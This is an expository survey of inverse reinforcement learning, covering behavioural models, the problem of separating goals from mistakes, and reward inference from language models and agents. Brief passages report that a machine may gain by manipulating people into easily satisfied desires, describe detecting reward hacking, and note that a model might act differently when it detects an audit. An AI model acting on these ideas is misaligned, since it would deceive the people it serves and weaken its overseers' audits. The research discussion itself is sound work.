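The person draws a policy once and keeps to it, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer which one. The person is still more likely to draw a policy with a higher return, but after seeing four walks along route A, the observer expects a fifth.

The new model was tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In all three kitchens, the softmax model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behavioural cloning trained on recordings of other players, although it had seen no human data before each game began and each game lasted less than three minutes.

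The observer in these tests knew the reward, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring it to future work. When the reward must be inferred, the choice of behavioural model can change how strongly the same behaviour supports a preference. Suppose a person who prefers route A takes it with probability 0.7, and one who prefers route B takes A with probability 0.3. If each walk is an independent choice, as the softmax model assumes, four walks along A favour a preference for A by 30 to 1. If the person chose a route once and then stuck to it, the four walks count as a single choice, and the odds are only 2.3 to 1.

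### Similar options

LESS, a model proposed by Bobu and colleagues, corrects a different fault, the extra weight that softmax choice gives to groups of similar routes. It divides exp(reward) for each route by a measure of how many other routes have similar features. In their online study, 47.5 percent of people went left when there was one good route on each side. With two more routes on the right, softmax choice predicted that 23 percent would go left and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. Of the 37 people tested, 41 percent went left.

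Bobu and colleagues then simulated demonstrators that followed either softmax choice or LESS, and inferred rewards with both models. Each model inferred rewards better when it matched the demonstrator. When the demonstrator followed LESS, the softmax model learned too little from routes that resembled many others and too much from unusual ones. LESS is therefore an improvement only for people who group similar routes together.

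Each of these models corrects one fault and leaves others. They also assume the demonstrator's way of choosing stays fixed, whereas *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator that is still learning.

### Signs of a wrong model

Repeated identical mistakes are the easiest sign to check for. Suppose 100 people make ten choices each in room B and turn back 15 percent of the time overall, as softmax choice predicts at β = 1 for people who want C. If 15 of them turned back every time and the other 85 never did, the model is wrong, because it gives each person a chance of less than one in 100 million of turning back ten times in a row. Pooling the data would hide this, so the observer has to check whether a person who has just made a mistake is more likely than others to make it again.

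Another sign is poor prediction of behaviour that was not used to fit the reward. The Overcooked players are an extreme case, since softmax choice failed to predict them even with the right reward. Good prediction is weaker evidence. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that infers a strong liking for cigarettes will predict this person's behaviour well but be wrong about what they value.

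A strange inferred reward is also a reason to suspect that the behavioural model is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* compares two explanations of simulated drivers with limited attention. One models the limited attention directly. The other assumes unlimited attention, so it has to add a reward for driving over patches of ice to explain the behaviour.

The error may also come from incomplete recordings. If a doctor saw something at the bedside that nobody wrote down, a sensible treatment can look like a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the demonstrator's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible alternative explanation to a strange preference.

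Finally, the observer can refit the reward under several plausible models and see which conclusions change. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator that stays in A but goes right from B has a reward for A between 0.9 and 1 times its reward for C. If the demonstrator looks only one room ahead, A's reward can be anywhere between 0 and C's. Both models imply that the demonstrator likes C at least as much as A, but the conclusion that it likes them almost equally follows only if it plans well.

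## Inferring the goal and the irrationality together

Refitting the reward under several behavioural models helps only if one of them is close to the truth, and nobody has a complete list of the ways people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring the behavioural model along with the reward doesn't solve this problem without further assumptions, no matter how much behaviour the observer sees.

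### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the demonstrator's real procedure for turning a reward into behaviour its planner. The planner includes the demonstrator's skill as well as all its biases. In symbols, it is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to split it into a reward and a planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say the student misjudged the work, which is a fault in the planner. But a student who enjoys long nights of writing and doesn't care about deadlines could have behaved the same way.

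Armstrong and Mindermann simplify the task by assuming that the observer already knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that never come up, so further observation can't add anything. They first prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

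The planner needn't ignore the reward. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor goes right in both rooms, and an observer claims that it wants to be in A. The behaviour fits this claim if the demonstrator always makes the worst possible plan, because the worst it can do by its own standards is to leave A and end up in C for good. An observer who knew the planner could find out which room the demonstrator wants by changing the environment, but this doesn't help when the planner is unknown. If someone rewires the buttons in A so that "stay" leads towards C, a demonstrator that wants C and plans well presses "stay", and so does one that wants A and plans as badly as possible.

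### What an apprentice could lose

An apprentice that can't exclude any reward might still look for a policy that is fairly safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no such policy exists, using a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. For every policy the apprentice might choose,

its largest loss under any reward ≥ ½ × the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

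To see why, take a reward R and its opposite, −R. Under R, the apprentice's loss is the best policy's return minus its own. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the loss is the apprentice's return under R minus the worst policy's return under R. The two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of them is at least half that gap.

If rewards in the corridor can range from −1 to 1, an apprentice that starts in A can lose at most 20, by collecting −1 at every step when it could have collected 1. Whatever it does, it loses at least 10 under some reward function. An apprentice that copies the walk to C loses the full 20 if the demonstrator gets 1 for staying in A and −1 for everything else.

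This bound covers every reward, including ones nobody would take seriously. An observer with a sensible prior can expect to do much better, but still needs a source for that prior.

### Five explanations of one walk

Machine learning has many theorems of this kind, called "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible problem is equally likely, no method does better on average than any other. The usual solution is Occam's razor, which gives simpler explanations a higher prior probability. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that this works when a program learns from labelled examples, although the advantage may be small. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it doesn't work for inferring planners and rewards.

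They build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The table gives the corridor version of each, followed by the sensible explanation and its exact opposite.

| Planner | How it chooses | Reward | What an apprentice with this reward does in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | goes right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | anything |
| Greedy | highest immediate reward | 1 for going right and for being in C, 0 for staying in A or turning back | goes right |
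| Anti-greedy | lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right and for being in C, 0 for staying in A or turning back | stays forever |
| Rational | highest total reward | 1 in C | goes right |
| Anti-rational | lowest total reward | −1 in C | never goes to C |

The indifferent demonstrator wants nothing and acts from habit. The greedy one wants only to do what it already does, and the anti-greedy one does what it wants to avoid. The greedy demonstrator's reward would also explain the behaviour of a perfect planner, but it has the same flaw as the shaped reward that failed after the rewiring, because it is attached to the old actions rather than to their results.

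Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs only one more short instruction.
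2. Given the policy, each degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions. For the indifferent planner, these amount to "ignore the reward and return this policy".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair of all.

A similar trick reverses the goal in any explanation. If we negate the reward and have the planner negate it again before using it, the two negations cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Every pair of planner and reward therefore has a counterpart of nearly the same length with exactly the opposite goal, and an apprentice that picked the wrong pair would work against the demonstrator.

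All five pairs in the table fit the policy perfectly, so only the prior can favour one over another.

### How far the argument depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes pages to write. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which their basic operations, such as finding the action with the highest reward or reversing a sign, are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

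Even in an ordinary language, a slightly longer explanation can be much less probable, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. A twin that needs ten more bits is about 1,000 times less probable. But those odds come from the notation, not from the demonstrator. In a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest number, which would suit engineers who solve minimisation problems, the anti-rational planner may be the shorter one.

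### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

So far the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. A simplicity prior would clearly favour them only if the sensible pair were much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but present it as a conjecture, for three reasons.

Their first reason is that human biases are complicated. In one study, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second reason is that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in another study disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds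 after hearing an argument. A division of behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore contains information about the person who made it that isn't in the behaviour. The third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for making this division and haven't found one.

None of these reasons is conclusive. A person's behaviour reflects all of their biases, so if the biases are complex, the policy is too, and so is every degenerate pair that contains it. The sensible pair may itself be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a demonstrator takes the best route to C in a thousand different buildings, a list of its moves would fill many pages, but "plans well and wants C" takes only a few lines. The shortest program for the indifferent planner would then contain those lines plus an instruction to ignore the reward, making it slightly longer than the program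 for the sensible pair.

Specifying which choices are mistakes may also take little information. If 1,000 programs of about the same length generate the behaviour, it takes about ten bits to specify one of them.

Physics has a similar problem, though it rarely worries anyone. A physicist could explain the world with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that will happen. Scientists reject this explanation because the real laws presumably describe the same events far more briefly.

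The comparison with physics is limited because the physicist mainly wants predictions, and a strange division between laws and initial conditions can still give the right ones. The builder of an apprentice separates the reward from the demonstrator's planner and gives it to a better planner, so a wrong division between the two does harm even if it predicts everything the demonstrator does.

It is also doubtful that human behaviour comes from a reward and a planner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that human decisions come from a messy collection of interacting processes, which evolution optimised for reproduction. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might look more like a model of a brain than a reward and a planner, and someone would still have to decide which parts of it are goals and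 which are mistakes.

The conjecture therefore remains open. But the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it, because the sensible pair, whatever its length, has an equally simple counterpart with the opposite goal.

### Other ways to judge simplicity

The greedy pair is slow because the planner has to run the whole policy again for every action it considers, so a prior could penalise running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would not help against the indifferent planner, which takes no longer than the policy itself. They also sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs can run almost as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward's program code and take a shortcut.

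Penalising the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow others. For example, a demonstrator in the corridor might go right from A because it gets a reward for doing so, and go right from B out of habit.

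Fixing the planner in advance avoids the theorem, but if the assumed planner is wrong, all the problems of misspecification return. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, who fixed the planner by assuming that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones, and applied a simplicity prior to goals alone. Their method estimates the probability that an observed system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device".

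Even once the planner is fixed, a preference for simple rewards cannot guarantee the right one. Skalse and Abate proved that if two rewards fit the data but differ in a way that matters, no rule for choosing between them can be right whichever one is true.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

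Some of these assumptions are hard to dispute. For example, the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-greedy and anti-rational explanations. It doesn't settle whether the student misjudged the work or enjoys writing at night, because the student does better than chance under either explanation. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding whether a particular habit like this is a preference or a mistake.

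Assumptions about a person's rationality matter most when the machine can influence the person it is learning from. If an advertisement leads someone to buy a product, a machine that assumes people always choose rationally will infer that the person likes the product, while one that assumes manipulative advertising can override judgement can infer very little. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may have a reason to manipulate people even if it thinks they are unlikely to be always rational. It can create desires that are very easy to satisfy, and the expected reward from satisfying them may outweigh its doubt.

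Evidence from outside the recorded behaviour can help, but it needs assumptions of its own. The simplest method is to ask people what they want. If a demonstrator in the corridor says "I'm going to C because I like it there", most listeners will find "wants C" much more plausible. But talking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational demonstrator that dreads C would say the same thing. The answer is useful because listeners assume that people mostly know what they want and say so honestly. That assumption is reasonable in many settings, but people's reports of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

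The process that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead to the same action.

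If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she was trying to win money or to lose to Bob. She would be trying to win if the code estimated her chance of winning from the cards and bet when it was above half, and trying to lose if it estimated that chance from Bob's behaviour and bet when it was below half. But this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

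### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might make it possible to learn the planner: that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, and that the demonstrator plans almost optimally. Both methods also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in all similar tasks, which is a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts for different problems.

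The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One kind of agent planned optimally, and five kinds each had a bias, such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or giving in to temptation. Six more were the same agents with softmax errors added. The planner was a neural network designed to imitate repeated use of Bellman's equation.

When the rewards were known for 7,000 mazes, Shah and colleagues trained the network on those mazes, then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table shows the true reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

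| Method | All 12 kinds of demonstrator | Optimal | Softmax errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes softmax choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learns planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learns planner from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
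| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet the version without that start predicted the demonstrators' moves in new mazes better than any other method. For optimal demonstrators, for example, it was right 72 percent of the time, against 64 percent with the near-optimal start. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this, since a planner and reward pair can predict behaviour well and still contain the wrong reward.

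The last row shows how much the network's imprecision hurt the results. The exact planner ignored biases, but it did better than the learned planners for all six kinds of demonstrator without softmax errors, five of which were biased. It failed badly for some of the noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that networks would have to become better planners before learning people's biases this way was practical.

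A later method avoids that weakness by not modelling the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is known. In the same mazes, the method did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' known-reward method for every kind of demonstrator, and came close to the maximum.

It can also learn from behaviour that makes no attempt to achieve the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means the object got no closer to its target and 1 means it was there throughout, policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward. In another test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. Policies trained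 on the inferred reward scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true reward, while three imitation methods ended up no closer to the goal than they started. An observer can learn as much from a demonstrator that always heads the wrong way as from one that heads the right way, once it has examples that show which kind it is watching.

The main drawback is the need for those examples. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score in the circling test fell to 0.50. The labels came from a simulator, and nobody has such labels for what people want from their lives. An experimenter can tell volunteers which goal to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did to measure β, but must then assume that people pursue an assigned goal the way they pursue their own. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee likewise requires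 the same kind of behaviour in training and in use.

In some situations, few people would dispute the goal. Rawat and Rust mention a server in a game such as tennis, who presumably wants to win. If the analyst assumes this goal, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and restricts the form that the server's beliefs can take, the analyst can infer those beliefs from the server's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did the reverse, assuming a limited planner and inferring people's goals.

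### Unlimited data

Christiano's essay describes a version of the problem with unlimited data and computing power. The observer has a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, including their answers to every possible question, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

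The difficulty comes from wanting a machine to do better than the person it learns from. Even a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour would only let it imitate a human. To do better, it has to separate the person's mistakes from the rest of their behaviour, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". The usual training method rewards accurate predictions, which can't teach a model this distinction because the behaviour it predicts includes the mistakes. Cognitive science may not help either. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals.

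The problem is much less serious in narrow tasks where people do nearly as well as possible and a simple model of errors is roughly right. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another. Designing a city is different, because nobody knows what a person who made no mistakes would build.

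## Inferring rewards from language models and software agents

A language model is in some ways an easier demonstrator to study than a person. Its developer can run it as often as needed, put it in any situation and read all its weights and activations. If researchers chose the reward the model was trained on, they can also compare the inferred reward with the true one.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

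A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text followed by the new token, so the dynamics are known and deterministic.

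This removes the usual need to estimate transition probabilities. It also means each action has only one outcome, so the reward can't differ between outcomes in a way that behaviour doesn't reveal. These advantages end once the model calls a software tool or waits for a user's reply, because the next state then depends on something the observer can't fully predict.

Unlike an agent in the corridor, a language model generating text can't return to an earlier state. Each text has exactly one predecessor, and two texts that differ in their first word can never become the same text. Fu and colleagues' guarantee for state-only rewards therefore fails, because it requires all the states to be linked, and here the only linked states are texts that differ just in their last token. Assuming a state-only reward would rule out little anyway, since the state includes the token just chosen.

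We can still work out what the behaviour determines. Take a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with β = 1 and no discounting, and add up Cao and colleagues' formula over a whole response. The values in the middle cancel, as they do in potential shaping, which leaves

total reward of a response = log(probability of the response) + a constant for the prompt.

An observer who knows these probabilities can rank all the responses to one prompt by reward, but can't tell which words earned the reward or whether the model gets more reward for answering one prompt than another.

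With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so no program can compute Z by summing over all of them. *rePIRL* (2026), which infers rewards for the steps of a model's reasoning, instead estimates Z from a policy's samples, as guided cost learning does.

### Training on demonstrations

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations by next-token prediction, which is behavioural cloning. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared it with GAIL and with a method called IQLearn, which they rewrote so that its loss for each token is

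−log π(token | text so far) + λ × r².

Here r is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for the model's current probabilities and values. With λ = 0, this is ordinary next-token prediction. A larger λ ties the probability of each token more closely to the value of the text it leads to.

The models had 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and the tasks included summarising, translation and school mathematics. IQLearn gave small gains in the quality of responses and larger gains in their variety. On the smallest model, an IQLearn update took 196 milliseconds, against 189 for next-token prediction and 451 for GAIL. GAIL was also unstable and had to start from a model already trained with next-token prediction. Training the learner on its own text made its responses more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this helps less here than in robotics because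 a model can't take back a token, and so can't learn to recover fully from a mistake.

There was no true reward to compare with, so the test was whether the inferred reward was higher for better responses. The inferred reward's rank correlation with standard quality scores was 0.64 for one set of summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number counts. For next-token prediction, the correlation was close to 0 throughout.

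The reward in IQLearn is implicit in the network, which makes it hard to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method designed to learn a reward that people can inspect. PARED describes each response by eight features, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple discriminator learns to use these features to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's responses, and the logarithm of its output is the reward.

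Qwen2.5-3B learned from 4,000 demonstrations, which were responses GPT-5.1 had written for adults or children. A judge model then compared Qwen's responses from before and after training. Excluding ties, the trained model won 79.0 percent of comparisons after next-token prediction and 85.8 percent after further training on the inferred reward. Using the average of the two ratings as the reward instead lowered the figure to 73.8 percent, so the demonstrations added information about how to weigh the features. The result didn't hold for Gemma 3-4B, which won 75.9 percent of comparisons with the average rating and 61.8 percent with the inferred reward.

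An experiment with a frozen discriminator shows how such a reward can mislead. The discriminator had learned to treat longer responses as more like the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. When the learner trained on this fixed reward, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The discriminator rated these responses above the demonstrations almost every time, but the learner's win rate was only 58.1 percent. Refitting the discriminator during training kept responses near 648 tokens. Anyone who took the frozen reward as a description of the demonstrator's goals would have concluded that GPT-5.1's goal was to write as much as possible. Wiliński and colleagues could find the fault quickly because length had its own coefficient.

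### Reconstructing a training reward

Other researchers try to recover a model's reward from its outputs after it has been trained with reinforcement learning. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. To reconstruct this reward, they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the original models and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher.

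The reconstructed rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with accuracies of 84 and 89 percent, slightly better than the true reward. They therefore detect toxicity well, but they are not exact copies of the true reward, which would have made the same mistakes as it did. The choice of pairs also gave the method information about what to detect. Retraining the smaller model on its reconstructed reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, close to the 6.7 percent achieved with the true reward. For the larger model, even the true reward had lowered the probability only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent, so a similar result with the reconstructed reward is weak evidence that the reconstruction was accurate.

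Eight inferred versions of the smaller model's reward performed about equally well but assigned different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The model was trained on only one reward, so this variety comes from the inference. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless see it as a strength, because each version may represent a different human preference. Some of the differences may not matter, since scores of 5 and 0 express the same preference between two responses as 0 and −5.

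*The Alignment Auditor*, by an overlapping team, infers a posterior over rewards instead of choosing a single reward. It treats a whole response as one action, uses a Gaussian prior and a fixed β, and adds data in five rounds. The researchers tested it on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. A model trained on the average reward after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, changing the subject or breaking off. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent.

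The posterior narrowed with each round, which the researchers take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. The narrowing shows that the data excluded rival weights for the chosen features. But a posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer if the features or the choice rule are wrong, so the test of training a new model is stronger evidence.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a behavioural model that suits the way developers train language models. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the one they started with, the base model. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

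(base model's probability) × exp(reward),

if the reward is measured in units of that penalty. Suppose the base model gives a long answer 20 percent of the time and a short one 80 percent, and training changes this to 60 and 40. The long answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.2) − ln(0.4/0.8), or 1.79. An observer who ignored the base model would put the difference at only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

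To estimate this reward from samples, their program mixes one response from the trained model with several from the base model and learns to identify the trained model's response. In tests where the true reward was known, the estimate's correlation with it was at least 0.89. Models trained on the estimated reward won about half of their comparisons with the original trained model. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and aim only for one that explains how training changed the model. A habit that the base model already had, such as flattery, gets no reward if training left it unchanged.

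They then split the reward into simpler features and looked for the ones that contribute unusually heavily in known examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. These features identified hacked responses with over 90 percent precision. But the auditor first needs examples of the misbehaviour, so the method may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed.

All these studies also assume that the model behaves the same way during an audit as it does elsewhere, which may be false if it can detect the audit.

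### Rewards written as code

A language model can also be the observer. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have one write the inferred reward as a Python function of the state:

1. The language model looks at demonstrations and at recordings of random behaviour, and writes several candidate functions.
2. A program scores each function with the AIRL loss, which is better when the function gives high values to the demonstrator's states and low values to the others.
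3. The language model sees the code of a promising function along with states that it scored badly, and rewrites it. The program keeps the best versions and repeats this step.
4. If needed, a new agent trains on the best reward, and its recordings become further negative examples.

The table shows success rates on some tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000.

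| Task | Trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks, one agent | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The researchers invented the matching-door task, so the language model could not have seen it in public code. GRACE achieved less than half the result of the true reward on this task, but matched it on another new task.

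GRACE's rewards produced slightly better average scores than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of four simulated robots. It did worse on the humanoid, perhaps because the language model had trouble reading long lists of numbers. GRACE also inferred rewards for three clock tasks, such as setting a timer, from 8 to 12 recordings per task of people using Android phones. Agents then trained on these rewards in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. The rewards perfectly separated the recordings from negative examples, but the negative examples came from other apps, so recognising the clock app would have achieved much of this separation.

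GRACE has no explicit penalty for long programs. It favours simple ones because the language model tends to write the kind of function a programmer would. In the corridor, "1 if the room is C" takes one line, while the shaped reward needs a separate penalty for each wrong action. A prior towards short code would favour the first, although both fit the behaviour equally well. This prior wouldn't favour either "1 if the room is C" or "−1 if the room is A" over the other, because they are equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection also applies, because reversing a goal takes only a minus sign.

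The language model's prior reflects what people usually want from keys, doors and timers, which may explain why eight demonstrations are enough. The same prior could mislead an auditor looking for a strange goal. A person can at least read a reward written as code and object to it, provided that the code describes only the goal. When training goes badly, Sapora and colleagues tell the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the demonstrations. This helps the learner but mixes hints about how to reach the goal with the goal itself.

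### Looking inside the agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares an agent's behaviour with what an observer can read from its internal activity. The agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid world and had to reach a goal square.

The agent usually did well, but some of its mistakes suggested another goal. In one maze with a useless key, it picked up the key on 17 percent of its walks, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might infer a small reward for keys. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

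They then trained probes, small networks that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were correct about 70 percent of the time and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map decoded by the probes, which suggests that many errors came from the model's imprecise internal map of the grid.

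That figure needs a baseline, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real map can easily be right on a slightly different one. The decoded map also explained the agent's moves less well overall, with 83 percent of them optimal on it and 87 percent on the real map. The researchers attribute this to forcing each blurred position into a single square. Allowing several candidate squares raised agreement above the real map's level, but it also makes almost any move easier to justify.

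In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added inverse reinforcement learning to this approach. They recorded 3,194 decisions by the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. They inferred a value for each state, assuming softmax choice with β = 1 between the squares the agent could enter next. Values inferred from the model's activity after it had reasoned predicted 45 percent of its moves in new cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The same method recovered the best moves much more reliably, so the activity contained useful information that the agent didn't always act on. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

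Information that can be read from a model doesn't necessarily control its actions. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its move changed to match. Editing its internal activity during the reasoning had much less effect. Similarly, edits in the earlier evaluation changed the agent's moves only when they covered all layers of the network at once.

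Internal evidence can help most with beliefs. If the demonstrator in the corridor turns back from B, it may want A, or it may want C and believe that C is on the left. Its behaviour is the same either way, but researchers could distinguish the two with a reliable map of its beliefs. These probes can't identify goals in the same way. The researchers trained them to find the square labelled as the goal in the prompt, so a probe shows that the model represents that square but not that it wants to get there. To train a probe for wants, researchers would need examples of agents whose wants they already know.

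How an agent was trained provides another kind of evidence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied small networks, not language models, that learned to find a coloured shape in a maze. Many then trained on a second shape. When offered two objects they had never seen together, the agents had fairly consistent preferences. A softmax model with one score per object correctly predicted the favourite in 90 percent of new pairs.

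The preferences depended on the whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target didn't share them, and reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent preferred. Two agents that both pursue the current target may therefore choose differently when offered something else. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts these choices from the sequence of training tasks alone, and it also worked for kinds of sequence they hadn't fitted it to. An observer could use these predictions as a prior, but would first need to fit the model to the choices of similar agents.
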